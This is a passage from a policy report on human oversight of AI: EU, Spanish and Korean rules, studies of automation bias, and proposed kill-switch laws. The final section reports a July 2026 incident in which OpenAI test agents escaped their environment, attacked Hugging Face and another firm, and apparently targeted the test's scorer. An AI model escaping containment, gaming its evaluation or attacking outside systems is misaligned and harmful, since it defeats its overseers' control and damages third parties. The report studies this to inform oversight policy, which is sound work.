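A provider of a listed system can still avoid these requirements if it decides that its product poses no significant risk, for example because it is not meant to replace or influence an assessment that a person has already completed. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, the legal scholars Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) object that no authority checks this judgement beforehand, and that people may over-rely even on a system meant only to support them. The lender's software probably doesn't qualify for this exemption. The law firm CMS's *EU Commission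 opens public discusson on draft guidelines* mentions an exception for profiling, which means automatically evaluating someone's personal characteristics, and scoring borrowers is a clear case of it.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) deal with which systems are high-risk and don't explain how to meet the oversight duty. They won't be binding, but Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) expects national authorities to use them as a benchmark. The consultation closed on 23 June 2026, and the Commission had apparently not adopted a final version by early December. Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) reported that further guidelines on compliance would follow, but none on Article 14 seems to have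 appeared.

The July 2026 Omnibus left the wording of Articles 14 and 26 alone, but other parts of it affect their reach. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lets the Commission limit Article 14 for AI in products whose own safety laws already protect people equally well. The regulation's preamble also clarifies a grace period, which may matter more to borrowers. A supplier that has lawfully sold a system model before the duties begin can keep selling it without meeting them, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A scoring product launched in November 2027 that shows only a score could therefore stay on sale for years. Suppliers often retrain credit models, so the effect of the grace period will depend largely on whether retraining counts as a significant design change.

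### Spain's advice on compliance

Until the Commission or the standards bodies publish more guidance, one of the most detailed official accounts of how to comply is a non-binding guide from Spain's AI supervisory agency (AESIA, 2025). The guide draws on a pilot scheme with companies and includes two invented examples: a system that awards public aid to families and an insulin pump that proposes doses.

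AESIA recommends keeping a human in the loop for most high-risk uses. In the aid example, an official validates every amount before the family gets it. The agency doesn't favour letting a system act first and having people reverse its mistakes later, because some harm to people's rights is hard to undo. This advice is stricter than Article 14, which lets oversight vary with the risk. If the lender had an officer spend ten minutes on every application, it would pay $1 million a year, compared with $400,000 for reviewing only refusals.

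The agency's most useful idea is what it calls a forced error mode. The supplier builds in a setting that deliberately produces wrong outputs, such as an aid amount that doesn't fit the family's income, and the deployer checks whether its staff notice. AESIA also wants the system to record both its proposal and the person's final decision. It wants explanations that a refused family can understand, including what would have made them eligible, and a way to switch the system off at once, with a plan for keeping the service running.

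The guide lists 32 items of documentation but sets no minimum review time, maximum caseload or pass mark for the forced error test, so a company could produce all 32 and still give its staff thirty seconds to review each file.

### Fitting out the lender's software

The table shows how the supplier and the lender might divide the work for each of the five abilities.

| Ability | What the supplier builds | What the lender still has to do |
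|---|---|---|
| Understand limits and monitor | Error rates for different kinds of applicant, and an alert if refusals jump from 40% to 50% in a week | Have someone investigate the alert |
| Stay aware of automation bias | A screen that shows the application before the score, and a test mode with planted errors | Run the tests and retrain officers who miss the errors |
| Interpret the output | The main factors behind the score, with the source and date of each | Give officers time to compare them with the payslips |
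| Disregard or override | An override button that asks for a short reason | Avoid penalising officers who use it |
| Stop | A stop button that sends new applications to a queue | Keep staff who can assess applications by hand |

The applicant whose score is eight points too low because of an old salary figure has a much better chance with this software. The officer sees that the figure is three years old, opens the payslip, corrects the salary and runs the score again. But this happens only if an officer opens the file, which Article 14 doesn't guarantee.

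When the system is stopped, holding files in a queue is safer than automatically refusing or approving everyone, because either would cause harm. But five officers who can together handle 190 files a day would then face 475, so the queue would grow by 285 a day and pass 1,400 within a working week. A manager who knows this will hesitate to stop the system over a suspected fault, so the number of trained staff in reserve partly determines whether the stop function is usable.

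The supplier may have built its product on a general-purpose model that another company hosts. Article 14 binds the supplier because it sells the credit-scoring system. The Omnibus text requires the supplier and the model company to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the supplier needs. If the model company can't explain what drives the model's outputs, the supplier may have nothing reliable to put in the "main factors" column and would do better to choose a simpler model.

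### Whether the supplier is the right target

Laux and Ruschemeier's main criticism is that the law makes only the provider responsible for automation bias, when the lender should be responsible as well or instead. Psychologists trace the bias partly to the system's design, but also to tiredness, workload, training, the working environment and whether people have to answer for their decisions. The lender controls most of these factors, but the law mentions automation bias only in the article on the provider's duties.

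They suggest reading the two articles together, so that the "training" and "support" in Article 26 include help in resisting automation bias. This reading is sensible, but a lender could answer that legislators chose to mention it only for providers.

They also worry that suppliers will treat the duty as merely one to notify users. A line on the login screen saying "You may rely too much on this score" would arguably make officers aware of the risk without changing how they work. The two scholars reject this interpretation because paragraph 1 requires oversight to be effective.

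Even on their stricter interpretation, enforcement is difficult for the same reason that Colorado's ban on defaulting to the system's output is hard to enforce. Researchers usually establish bias from many decisions in an experiment, and re-enacting a lender's whole process would be expensive. A regulator would probably have to rely on an expert who examined what the lender told its officers and how quickly they closed their files.

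The regulator also needs to know what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example in which hiring software selects three of ten women and four of ten men for interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, below the provider's fairness threshold of 80%. An overseer might reasonably see a difference of one person and do nothing, and it would be hard to tell whether she had deferred to the machine or used her judgement.

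AESIA's test mode would solve part of this problem, because the tester knows which outputs are wrong. If a lender's officers catch 20 of 50 planted errors, the inspector can estimate a detection rate of 40%, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. But officers who know they are being tested may pay more attention than usual. AESIA confines the mode to test environments because a planted error in live use could lead to a real one. That restriction is clearly right for an insulin pump, but a lender could add fictitious applicants to the daily queue without harming anyone, and the results would be a much better measure of its officers' normal work.

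Overcorrection is another danger. Article 14 mentions only automation bias, so a cautious supplier may design its product to make loan officers doubt it, and officers who doubt a correct approval will refuse good borrowers. Laux and Ruschemeier would prefer the harmonised standards to refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI, which would cover other biases too and bind both the supplier and the lender. This benchmark would keep up with the science, but a small supplier can't be expected to follow the psychology journals. They also suggest a checklist that experts revise every few years, which seems more practical. VDE's *Human oversight for high-risk AI systems* (2026), from a German engineering association, reports that the planned standard will cover measures for both providers and deployers, including the competence that the deployer's staff need.

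The argument for the EU's approach is that a later reviewer can't repair a bad design. No training will help an officer notice the date of a salary figure if the date isn't on the screen. The lender can't add the date itself, and a small lender has little power to make its supplier do so. Laux and Ruschemeier accept that the provider clearly controls the interface and the instructions.

Fixing the design once for every customer also costs little. Suppose the supplier spends $500,000 on the features in the table and serves fifty lenders of the same size, which together refuse 2.4 million applications a year. The features cost 21 cents per refusal in the first year. If they save an officer one minute per file, each review of a refusal costs 83 cents less.

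A supplier can influence staffing to some extent. Its software could reject a decision if the officer hasn't opened the payslip, or stop assigning files to someone who has already done forty that day. But lenders that want quick sign-offs would buy from a competitor, so suppliers are unlikely to add such limits unless the standard requires them of everyone. The critics are right that Article 14 can't prevent reviews that last thirty seconds, but that seems a better reason to add a caseload limit to Article 26 than to require less of suppliers.

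### South Korea's shorter duty

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires businesses to arrange for people to manage and supervise "high-impact" AI, meaning systems that may significantly affect people's lives, safety or basic rights in listed fields such as health care, energy, hiring and loan screening. Businesses also have duties on risk management, explanation, user protection and records. The supervision requirement is brief. It doesn't list what supervisors must be able to do, and the Act has no two-person rule. The Act leaves the details to the government, which promised not to impose fines for at least a year.

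The Korean duty falls on businesses that develop AI and on those that offer products or services using it. This avoids the EU's odd split over automation bias, though each business may assume that the other is handling supervision. A lender that buys scoring software for its own use might also count only as a user of AI. The supplier would then have to arrange supervision by the lender's officers, whom it doesn't employ, making the mismatch that Laux and Ruschemeier criticise worse than in the EU.

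Korean lenders may also have more room to argue about which systems the law covers. Since the definition depends partly on how much a system affects people, a lender could claim that its system has little effect because officers make the final decision. The Commission's draft guidelines rule out that argument in the EU.

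## Testing whether human reviewers catch errors

Laws that require human review assume that a competent person will correct some of a system's mistakes without making many new ones. Researchers have tested this assumption for years, mostly with doctors, and both supporters and critics of review can find results that support their position. Part of the confusion comes from counting the mistakes that reviewers correct but not the ones they add.

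### Corrected mistakes and new ones

The lender decides 10,000 applications a month. Suppose its system wrongly refuses 100 applicants, as assumed earlier, and approves 100 who can't repay. An officer reviews every file and may change any decision. She corrects 40% of the 200 mistakes, or 80, but also overturns 3% of the 9,800 correct decisions, or 294. The lender now has 200 − 80 + 294 = 414 wrong decisions, more than twice as many as the system made alone. At five minutes a file, the work takes 833 hours a month, which costs $500,000 a year at $50 an hour.

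This officer isn't obviously careless, since she agrees with the system on 96% of files and catches two mistakes in five. But right decisions outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1, so even a low rate of wrongful reversals produces a lot of them. If e is the share of decisions that the system gets wrong, d the share of those that the reviewer corrects (detection), and f the share of right decisions that she overturns (false alarms), then review reduces the number of errors only if:

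f < d × e / (1 − e)

For the lender, that is 0.4 × 0.02 / 0.98, or about 0.8%. An inspector would learn little from counting overrides, because the officer's 374 reversals could look like diligence even though only about a fifth of them are right.

Who is harmed by the errors also depends on which decisions the officer reviews. If she reviews approvals and refusals alike, wrongful refusals rise from 100 to 237 a month and bad loans from 100 to 177. If she reviews only refusals, wrongful refusals fall to 60 and bad loans rise to 217. There are still more errors in total than with no review, but no applicant loses a loan because of her. Health insurance laws that require a professional only for refusals work the same way, and the insurer pays for most wrongful reversals. A legislature might reasonably accept more errors in total to protect patients. The case is weaker for loans, because a loan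 that someone can't repay hurts the borrower too.

The earlier estimates of what review would save the lender's applicants counted only corrected mistakes. They assumed that officers would catch 20 of the 100 wrongful refusals among 4,000 refusals a month. If those officers also overturn more than about 0.5% of the 3,900 correct refusals, they add more errors than they remove.

Intervening less would help the officer only a little, as signal detection theory explains. In this model, wrong decisions look more suspicious on average, and the reviewer intervenes when her suspicion passes a threshold. If she raises the threshold, she raises fewer false alarms but also catches fewer errors. If suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for right and wrong decisions, a 40% detection rate and a 3% false alarm rate mean that the two curves lie about 1.6 standard deviations apart. At the best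 threshold for this officer, she overturns about 18 decisions a month, which leaves 195 errors instead of 200. Cutting the errors to about 109 would take curves three standard deviations apart, again with the best threshold. An officer that good would catch 87% of mistakes at the same 3% rate of false alarms. To reach that level, she would need better information or more time.

### When the advice is wrong

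Automation bias makes reviewers less likely to catch errors, and the most quoted figure for it comes from a study of knee scans. In *Artificial intelligence suppression as a strategy to mitigate artificial intelligence automation bias*, Wang, Ding and colleagues (2023) had 40 clinicians diagnose torn knee ligaments with and without AI help. They attributed 45.5% of the errors clinicians made with AI help to automation bias. Bauer (2026), who runs a compliance firm, cites this figure in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* as evidence of a kind of failure that the AI Act's oversight article anticipates but cannot prevent.

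The figure is misleading on its own, because the clinicians' accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4% with the AI. Automation bias accounts for about 1.6 points of the remaining 3.6% error rate. The AI therefore prevented far more errors than it caused. The study is good evidence that people follow wrong advice, but not that they would do better without advice.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

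Experience helped, but more than half of the experts' ratings were still wrong when the suggestion was wrong. But the researchers made up the suggestions, so the study measures how radiologists respond to what they believe is AI advice. Radiologists would probably soon stop trusting a real product that was wrong on 30% of mammograms.

Language models produce the same effect. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 preprint, reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians with AI training. Diagnostic accuracy was 84.9% among those who received error-free recommendations and 73.3% among those who received some flawed ones, an adjusted gap of 14 percentage points. Both groups had a model's advice, so the trial doesn't show whether flawed advice is worse than none. It does suggest that a training course, the easiest thing for a legislature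 to require, leaves much of the problem in place.

### Comparing the pair with the better of the two

Experiments with deliberately wrong advice show how reviewers fail, but a legislature also needs to know how they do across all cases. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. They report differences as Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the spread of individual results.

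People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.23). The loss was slightly larger in tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options, as loan officers do (g = −0.27). Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation of its advice made no significant difference.

Both sides of the policy debate can use these results because each side starts from a different baseline. If the lender's officers now decide every loan by hand, buying the software and keeping the officers as reviewers will probably reduce errors. If the software already decides alone, adding officers will probably increase them. Researchers learn whether the officers or the software did better only after the test, and a lender that has never measured its officers' accuracy may not know.

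The result of combining people with AI depends most on which is better at the task. When people alone beat the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), but when the AI alone was better, adding a person made the result worse (g = −0.54). In an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. In an experiment with the same design that used photographs of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

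These are averages over very different experiments, many with crowdworkers or students, and most predate current language models. The AI was often no better than the tools a lender could buy several years ago. The pattern has since held in at least one careful study of professionals, an experiment with radiologists by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026). AI predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance on average, while information about the patient that the AI didn't have did.

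The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight, which is the opposite of automation bias. They also treated the predictions as independent of their own reading, although both came partly from the same image. A loan officer makes the same mistake if she sees an old salary in the file and a low score based on that salary, and counts them as two separate reasons to refuse. Automation bias and its opposite correspond to the two rates in the lender's calculation. Reviewers who trust the system too much miss its errors, those who trust it too little overturn correct decisions, and the same reviewer can do both.

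Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless someone can correct these habits, it is best to assign each case either to a person or to the AI, and rarely to a person with AI help. This is a problem for most of the laws described so far, under which an officer looks at an AI score and then decides.

### Whether overseers stop discrimination

Oversight is meant to prevent discrimination as well as improve accuracy. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), European Commission researchers Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested whether it does, in an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. No other study has come as close to testing the AI Act's assumption about oversight on the people the Act would apply to.

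The researchers had 528 members of the public do timed sums and play a game in which they could return or keep money that someone had lent them. The researchers then trained models to predict who would do well. The "generic" model used gender and nationality and strongly favoured men, while the "fair" model used neither attribute. Each professional then saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to, either alone, with the fair model's advice, or with the generic model's advice.

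The professionals were equally likely to follow either model, even though the researchers had told them which one they were using and that relying on the generic one might lead them to discriminate. Their oversight therefore did not stop the generic model from discriminating. The fair model reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, because people could still favour their own compatriots.

Participants had a financial reason to follow the generic model even though it was less fair. They earned more if the applicant they picked performed well, and the generic model was more accurate than the fairer one, at about 92% against 85% on the researchers' own data. Incentives in real companies are often similar, and participants said in follow-up interviews that they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness. Choosing between two applicants, as they did in the experiment,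 isn't quite the same as reviewing a finished decision. Even so, using a fairer system reduced gender bias more than having a professional check an unfair one.

The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary, recommends giving decision-makers clear guidance on when to override the AI and data on their own performance and possible biases. A lender could provide this data fairly cheaply by showing each loan officer every quarter how her overrides turned out.

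### Reviewing chatbots and software agents

Much less is known about people who supervise language models at work. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months while they reviewed a learning assistant's conversations with 159 statistics students. Each tutor read at least five conversations a week and gave feedback on the assistant's answers. The tutors found the work repetitive and couldn't tell whether their feedback changed anything.

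The researchers then changed the software so that tutors could filter which conversations to read, which made the task more interesting. Tutors also liked being able to share cases with each other. They still doubted that their work mattered, since the lecturer had used their feedback to update the assistant only once. The study doesn't measure how many bad answers the tutors caught, and eight people at one university are too few to settle much. But a one-hour laboratory test can't detect boredom over three months, which matters for reviewers such as loan officers, who do their jobs for years.

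Faas and colleagues point to interviews with developers who oversee software agents, which carry out tasks in many steps without waiting for instructions. Interviews can show what the job is like but not how many harmful steps the developers miss. Until someone measures that, the lender's formula is some guide, but it needs changing because it counts all errors equally. Stopping an agent unnecessarily may waste a minute, whereas missing a dangerous step may destroy a customer's database.

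Suppose one step in 10,000 is dangerous, and a supervisor catches 90% of the dangerous steps but also stops 3% of the harmless ones. She stops about 300 harmless steps for each dangerous step that occurs. If a false stop costs $2 and a missed disaster costs $1 million, her false stops are well worth the cost, since about $600 averts an expected loss of $900,000. But a supervisor whose alarms are false more than 99% of the time will be tempted to stop reading them, and she will then catch fewer than 90% of the dangerous steps.

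### What changes the result

The lender can most easily see what matters by changing the arrangement and recalculating. The figures in the table are illustrative, as the original rates were.

| Arrangement | Mistakes corrected | Right decisions overturned | Errors left | Hours a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 200 | 0 |
| Every file, five minutes each | 80 | 294 | 414 | 833 |
| Every file, one minute each, with detection of 10% and false alarms of 1% | 20 | 98 | 278 | 167 |
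| Every file, with false alarms cut to 0.5% | 80 | 49 | 169 | 833 |
| Every file, but a second officer must independently agree to each reversal | 32 | 9 | 177 | 864 |
| Only the 1,000 files most likely to be wrong, which contain 120 of the mistakes | 48 | 26 | 178 | 83 |

In this example, the rushed officer does less damage than the careful one because she changes less, but she is still worse than no officer at all. This result depends on the numbers chosen, and a careful officer with better information would do much better than both. In practice, overseers rarely have enough time. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes Ben Green, whose count of oversight policies appears earlier, on overseers with a tight schedule and many cases to review.

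Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave small groups of computer scientists and psychologists 20 minutes to check 82 AI-graded answers, about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier when they concentrated on borderline cases or the AI's known weaknesses.

How rare errors are matters even more than time. If the lender's system got 1,000 decisions wrong instead of 200, the original officer would correct 400 and spoil 270, so she would be useful with the same skills. Experiments usually plant many errors so that there are enough to count, as the mammogram study did with 30%. Their results may therefore make review look more useful than it would be where only 2% of decisions are wrong. They may also overstate how alert people stay, because an officer has little reason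 to expect a mistake when only one file in fifty contains one.

An officer who forms her own view before she sees the score should be harder to mislead. She might write down an income from the payslip and only then see that the system used a different figure. Faas and colleagues, in the tutor study, adopt the distinction between an overseer whose judgement stays separate from the system's and one whose judgement the system has partly shaped, and argue that effective checking needs some separate judgement. The reasoning is persuasive, but none of the experiments above isolates the effect. An independent assessment also takes much longer than a check. The two-officer arrangement in the table adds some independence for only 31 extra hours, provided that the second officer doesn't see why the first wanted the change.

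Training and warnings help somewhat. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) found that a warning gave some protection against the AI's bias in a classification task, but people who had AI support and a warning still made more errors than people who worked without AI. Whether the AI's error was a false positive or a false negative made no significant difference. Telling officers about automation bias, as the AI Act's design article requires providers to do, is therefore worthwhile but far from sufficient.

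Selective review looks like the most promising change. It takes a tenth of the hours and leaves about as few errors as the more time-consuming arrangements that work. It depends on picking files that are likely to contain mistakes, such as those with borderline scores, missing documents or old data. If the lender picked 1,000 files at random, they would contain about 20 mistakes, and the officer would correct 8 of them but introduce 29 new ones.

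Medical researchers are working on the reverse idea of withholding an AI's output where it is likely to mislead. Wang and colleagues proposed this for knee scans. Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, use a second model to withhold the first one's prediction when it is likely to be poor, so that the clinician decides unaided. They report that this can improve the combined performance of clinician and AI.

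Vaccaro and colleagues also favour dividing the work, though only three of their 106 experiments assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance. The gain in those three (g = 0.22) was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

A law can prevent companies from focusing human review on the cases where errors are most likely. Under California's medical rule, for example, an insurer can't give its doctors only the difficult cases. This is partly deliberate, because the legislature didn't want a machine refusing care even when the machine would probably be right. A legislature that cares mostly about accuracy would do better to require review of the cases where errors are concentrated, and to make companies such as lenders show how they identified those cases.

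### When the system outperforms its reviewer

Supervision may get weaker as AI improves, for two reasons that are easy to confuse. The first is that a better model leaves the reviewer fewer errors to correct, while she still overturns correct decisions. Suppose a better model cuts the lender's mistakes from 200 to 50 and the officer's error rates stay the same. She corrects 20 mistakes but wrongly overturns 299 correct decisions, leaving 329 errors. That is fewer than the previous 414, but she now adds a net 279 errors instead of 214. For her review to reduce errors, she must wrongly overturn fewer than 0.2% of correct decisions, a quarter of the previous limit. Wilson and colleagues similarly warn, based on the meta-analysis, that better models may lead to worse outcomes when humans and AI work together.

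The other reason is loss of skill. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) argues that people stay competent to oversee a system by doing the work that the system now does. A lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts may get worse at noticing that someone left out a clause on purpose. Bauer builds a formal model on a similar premise, that the ability to override "decays precisely when the system is good". Neither source measures the loss of skill. The World Economic Forum article reports an error rate of about 55% when pilots in a simulator could have cross-checked a faulty prompt, but this is evidence of automation bias, not lost skill. It is plausible that skills fade, and airlines make pilots fly by hand for that reason, but how fast a loan officer's skills would fade is unknown.

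Both points have decent replies. A system that is better on average can still be worse on files where a person has information it lacks, as with the radiologists who knew more about the patient. Checking is also often easier than doing. A loan officer who could never predict defaults as well as the software can still see that a payslip is three years newer than the salary on file. These replies are strongest for loans and weakest for a frontier model whose answer might be a long proof or a thousand lines of code, where overseers may be unable to tell a good result from a bad one, however many resources they have.

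The article proposes requiring reviewers to show that they can override the system and to practice regularly without it. The lender could have its officers decide 500 applications a month by hand, with the score hidden. At 20 minutes each, that would cost about $100,000 a year. It would also keep staff trained for days when the system is down and let the lender continuously compare the officers' decisions with the system's.

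### Having to prove that oversight works

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) draws the strongest conclusion from this kind of evidence. Green reviewed 41 policies and found two flaws. First, people mostly can't do what the policies expect, because they judge algorithms' output poorly and often override it when they shouldn't. Second, because the policies assume that human oversight works, a government can justify a bad algorithm by pointing to the official who supervises it, and agencies and vendors can avoid responsibility for the harm.

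Green would therefore replace human oversight with institutional oversight as the main safeguard. An agency that wants to use an algorithm for a decision would first have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the oversight it proposes works. The public would then have to review and approve the justification through a democratic process before the agency could start. This reverses the burden of proof under the AI Act, where a regulator who thinks a lender's oversight is useless has to show that it is.

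One reply is that review does more than catch errors. A woman refused a loan may want to explain her circumstances to someone who can listen, correct the record and give reasons, and she may think she is owed this even if the software is more accurate than any officer. Data protection law protects part of that interest by giving people the right to express their view and contest a decision. None of the experiments measures whether review serves this interest. But the reply supports review on request much better than it supports routine review, where an officer clicks through 10,000 files without the applicants knowing. It also fails where the officer has no real power to change the outcome, because being heard then does little for the applicant.

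Another reply is that bad results are a reason to improve review. Vaccaro and colleagues say their findings don't make combining people and AI a bad idea, and they want researchers to look for processes that work. In the grading study, Faas and colleagues borrow a list of four things an overseer needs: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to see the problem, control over their own state (not being exhausted, for instance) and the motivation to do the job properly. Most reviewers in most organisations lack at least one of these, so poor results may reflect the conditions of review rather than human limits.

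Green could accept all of this and still ask why anyone should use the system before the better process exists. The answer depends on what the agency would do otherwise. If officials would keep deciding alone, waiting would tend to mean worse decisions, because people usually do better with AI help than without it. If the algorithm would decide alone, requiring proof would delay a move to human review that might hurt people. A sensible law would require the agency to compare the system with both alternatives.

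Green wrote about governments, and the second stage doesn't carry over to a private lender, which has no voters. A regulator could still require the first. The lender could plant known errors in 50 files to estimate how often officers detect them. To show that a false alarm rate of 0.5% is really below the 0.8% limit, it would also need officers to review about 2,100 files known to be right, which takes some 180 hours and costs about $9,000. It is hard to know which files are right, because nobody finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid. The lender would have to build the test from files with checkable facts, such as a wrong salary or a missed payment that belonged to someone else, so the test wouldn't measure its officers' judgement of character. The same test is much harder for a frontier model, because nobody has yet seen the errors that matter most, so nobody can plant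 them.

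## Requiring that powerful models can be shut down

Reviewing each answer won't work for a frontier model, so legislators worried about such models have turned to a cruder form of control, a requirement that the models can be shut down. The main difficulties are deciding which models the requirement should cover and whether a shutdown would work when needed.

### California's vetoed bill

The best-known early attempt to write this duty into law was California's SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that the legislature passed in August 2024. Before starting to train a covered model, a developer would have had to be able to promptly carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the model's training and shutting down every copy and modified version that the developer controlled. The developer would also have had to write down in advance when it would order a shutdown, and to consider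 whether stopping the model might disrupt critical infrastructure, such as power or water.

The shutdown requirement in SB 1047 covered only copies that the developer controlled. This limit mattered most for companies that publish their model weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone needs to run the model. Once the weights are online, other people can run the model on their own computers, and the developer can't stop them. The bill would not have required developers to shut down those copies. It partly made up for this by separately requiring companies that rent out large computing clusters to be able to cut off any customer using enough computing power to train a covered model.

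The bill covered a model if its training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million at cloud prices when training began. It also covered a version made by further training a covered model, if the further training took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the thresholds for operations.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that it selected models by cost and size and ignored where people used them. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a "false sense of security". He also objected that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, and he wanted rules based on evidence about how AI was developing. He did not single out the shutdown duty in the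 message.

Newsom's reasons support changing which models the law covers more than they support dropping the shutdown requirement. A legislature can require a switch for expensive models and regulate cheap ones too. But SB 53, the frontier-model law California passed a year later, doesn't require developers to be able to shut down their models.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. It had "intentionally not enabled" safeguards, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), presumably because testers learn little about what a model could do if it refuses to attack. The agents escaped the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for developers. They ran on a GPT model and one that OpenAI had not released, according to Roll Call's *AI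 companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Reuters later reported that they had also compromised a client of Modal, another technology firm.

The first accounts suggested that the agents were trying to get the answers to the test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part in the attack, and that they seemed more focused on how the test's scorer worked.

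The dates of the attack matter for any shutdown requirement. OpenAI's August report dated the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents had probably done it, and announced this the next day. As far as anyone has reported, OpenAI had the means to stop its agents all along but didn't know there was anything to stop until a week after the attack ended.

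If a model does damage at a steady rate h until someone stops it, the total harm H depends on three delays:

H = h × (time to notice + time to decide + time to stop)

If a model caused $1 million of damage an hour, and people took a week to notice, four hours to decide to shut it down and one hour to do so, the damage would total $173 million. An instant switch would prevent $1 million of this, while noticing in half the time would prevent $84 million. The speed of the switch matters much more when everyone can see the incident, such as a model interfering with air traffic. If people notice within a minute and decide within another ten, a switch that takes an hour accounts for 85% of the harm.

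The incident revived the idea of a shutdown duty because it was the first widely known case of a leading company's models attacking an outsider without anyone intending it. Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917). Lieu's office also cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, in which 86% of voters supported requiring a shutdown capability. An off switch is easy to support if the question leaves out its possible drawbacks.

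### Four abilities and a ladder of milder measures

Under the bill's text, dated 13 July, the Secretary of Homeland Security would issue rules within 90 days of enactment, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Each covered company would have to maintain the technical capability to:

- stop the model's inference, meaning its production of output;
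- end users' access to it;
- suspend access for an account, a user or a pattern of use that the company or the Secretary identifies as risking an incident, a breach of the law or a breach of the company's terms;
- shut the model down.

The text doesn't explain how shutting a model down differs from stopping its inference. The difference could matter for agents, which write and launch ordinary programs. A program that an agent has started on someone else's server may keep running after the model stops. A careful rule would require the company to track the programs its agents have started, which is much more work than cutting off the model.

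A company that hosts its own model can already suspend access for everyone, as Anthropic showed in June 2026. The Commerce Department had used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models after the government learned of a way around one model's safeguards. According to Roll Call, Anthropic couldn't reliably verify its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended all access until the department lifted the controls later that month. The Act would therefore probably demand the most new work for suspending a single account or pattern of use, because the company has to know who its customers are and notice when many accounts belong to the same person.

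The Secretary must also consider requiring milder measures that match the severity and urgency of a risk. The company might slow the model's output, reduce its computing power, limit users' access, disable a single capability, suspend the model, or move dependent services to a backup or an earlier version. These measures would apply on credible evidence that an incident might happen, whereas an emergency order requires the Secretary to determine that one has happened. The Secretary must take into account whether the measures could disrupt critical infrastructure, which SB 1047 also addressed.

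The milder measures are probably the most useful part of the bill. If a company discovers that criminals are using its model's ability to run code, it can turn off that feature for the 3% of customers who use it without affecting the others. A company that could only shut the whole model down would have to choose between cutting off everyone and doing nothing, and would usually be tempted to do nothing.

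The binding rules are due after 90 days, but CISA's voluntary standards for shutting a model down are due after 180, so companies would have to comply for up to three months before the government published its advice on how to do so.

### Which models the Act covers

Besides the tests of $100 million in computing and $500 million in yearly revenue, the Act requires that the company operate the model, or a system that includes it, and offer it to others through a hosted service, a programming interface or similar means. Each of the three cases below challenges these tests in a different way.

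The Act applies most clearly to hosted models. For example, it would cover a company that spent $300 million on computing for a hosted model and earned $2 billion from it last year. But even for hosted models, the revenue must come from "such technology", and if each model is a separate technology, the Act wouldn't cover a company whose three models each earned $400 million, although they earned $1.2 billion in total. It also wouldn't cover a new company's first model until at least the January after its release. The cost test is unclear too. If cloud prices fell by 30% a year, a model that took $200 million of computing to train would take only $98 million two years later, and the text doesn't settle whether the Act would still cover it. SB 1047 avoided this problem by using the price at the start of training.

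The requirement is harder to apply to models with downloadable weights. A company that spends $150 million on training, publishes the weights and earns nothing from hosting apparently has no duty under the Act. A cloud company that hosts the same model for paying customers would have a duty only if it earned $500 million from the model, though it need not have trained it. If 60 hosting companies each earned $50 million a year from the model, none of them would have to be able to shut it down, even though it would bring in $3 billion a year in total.

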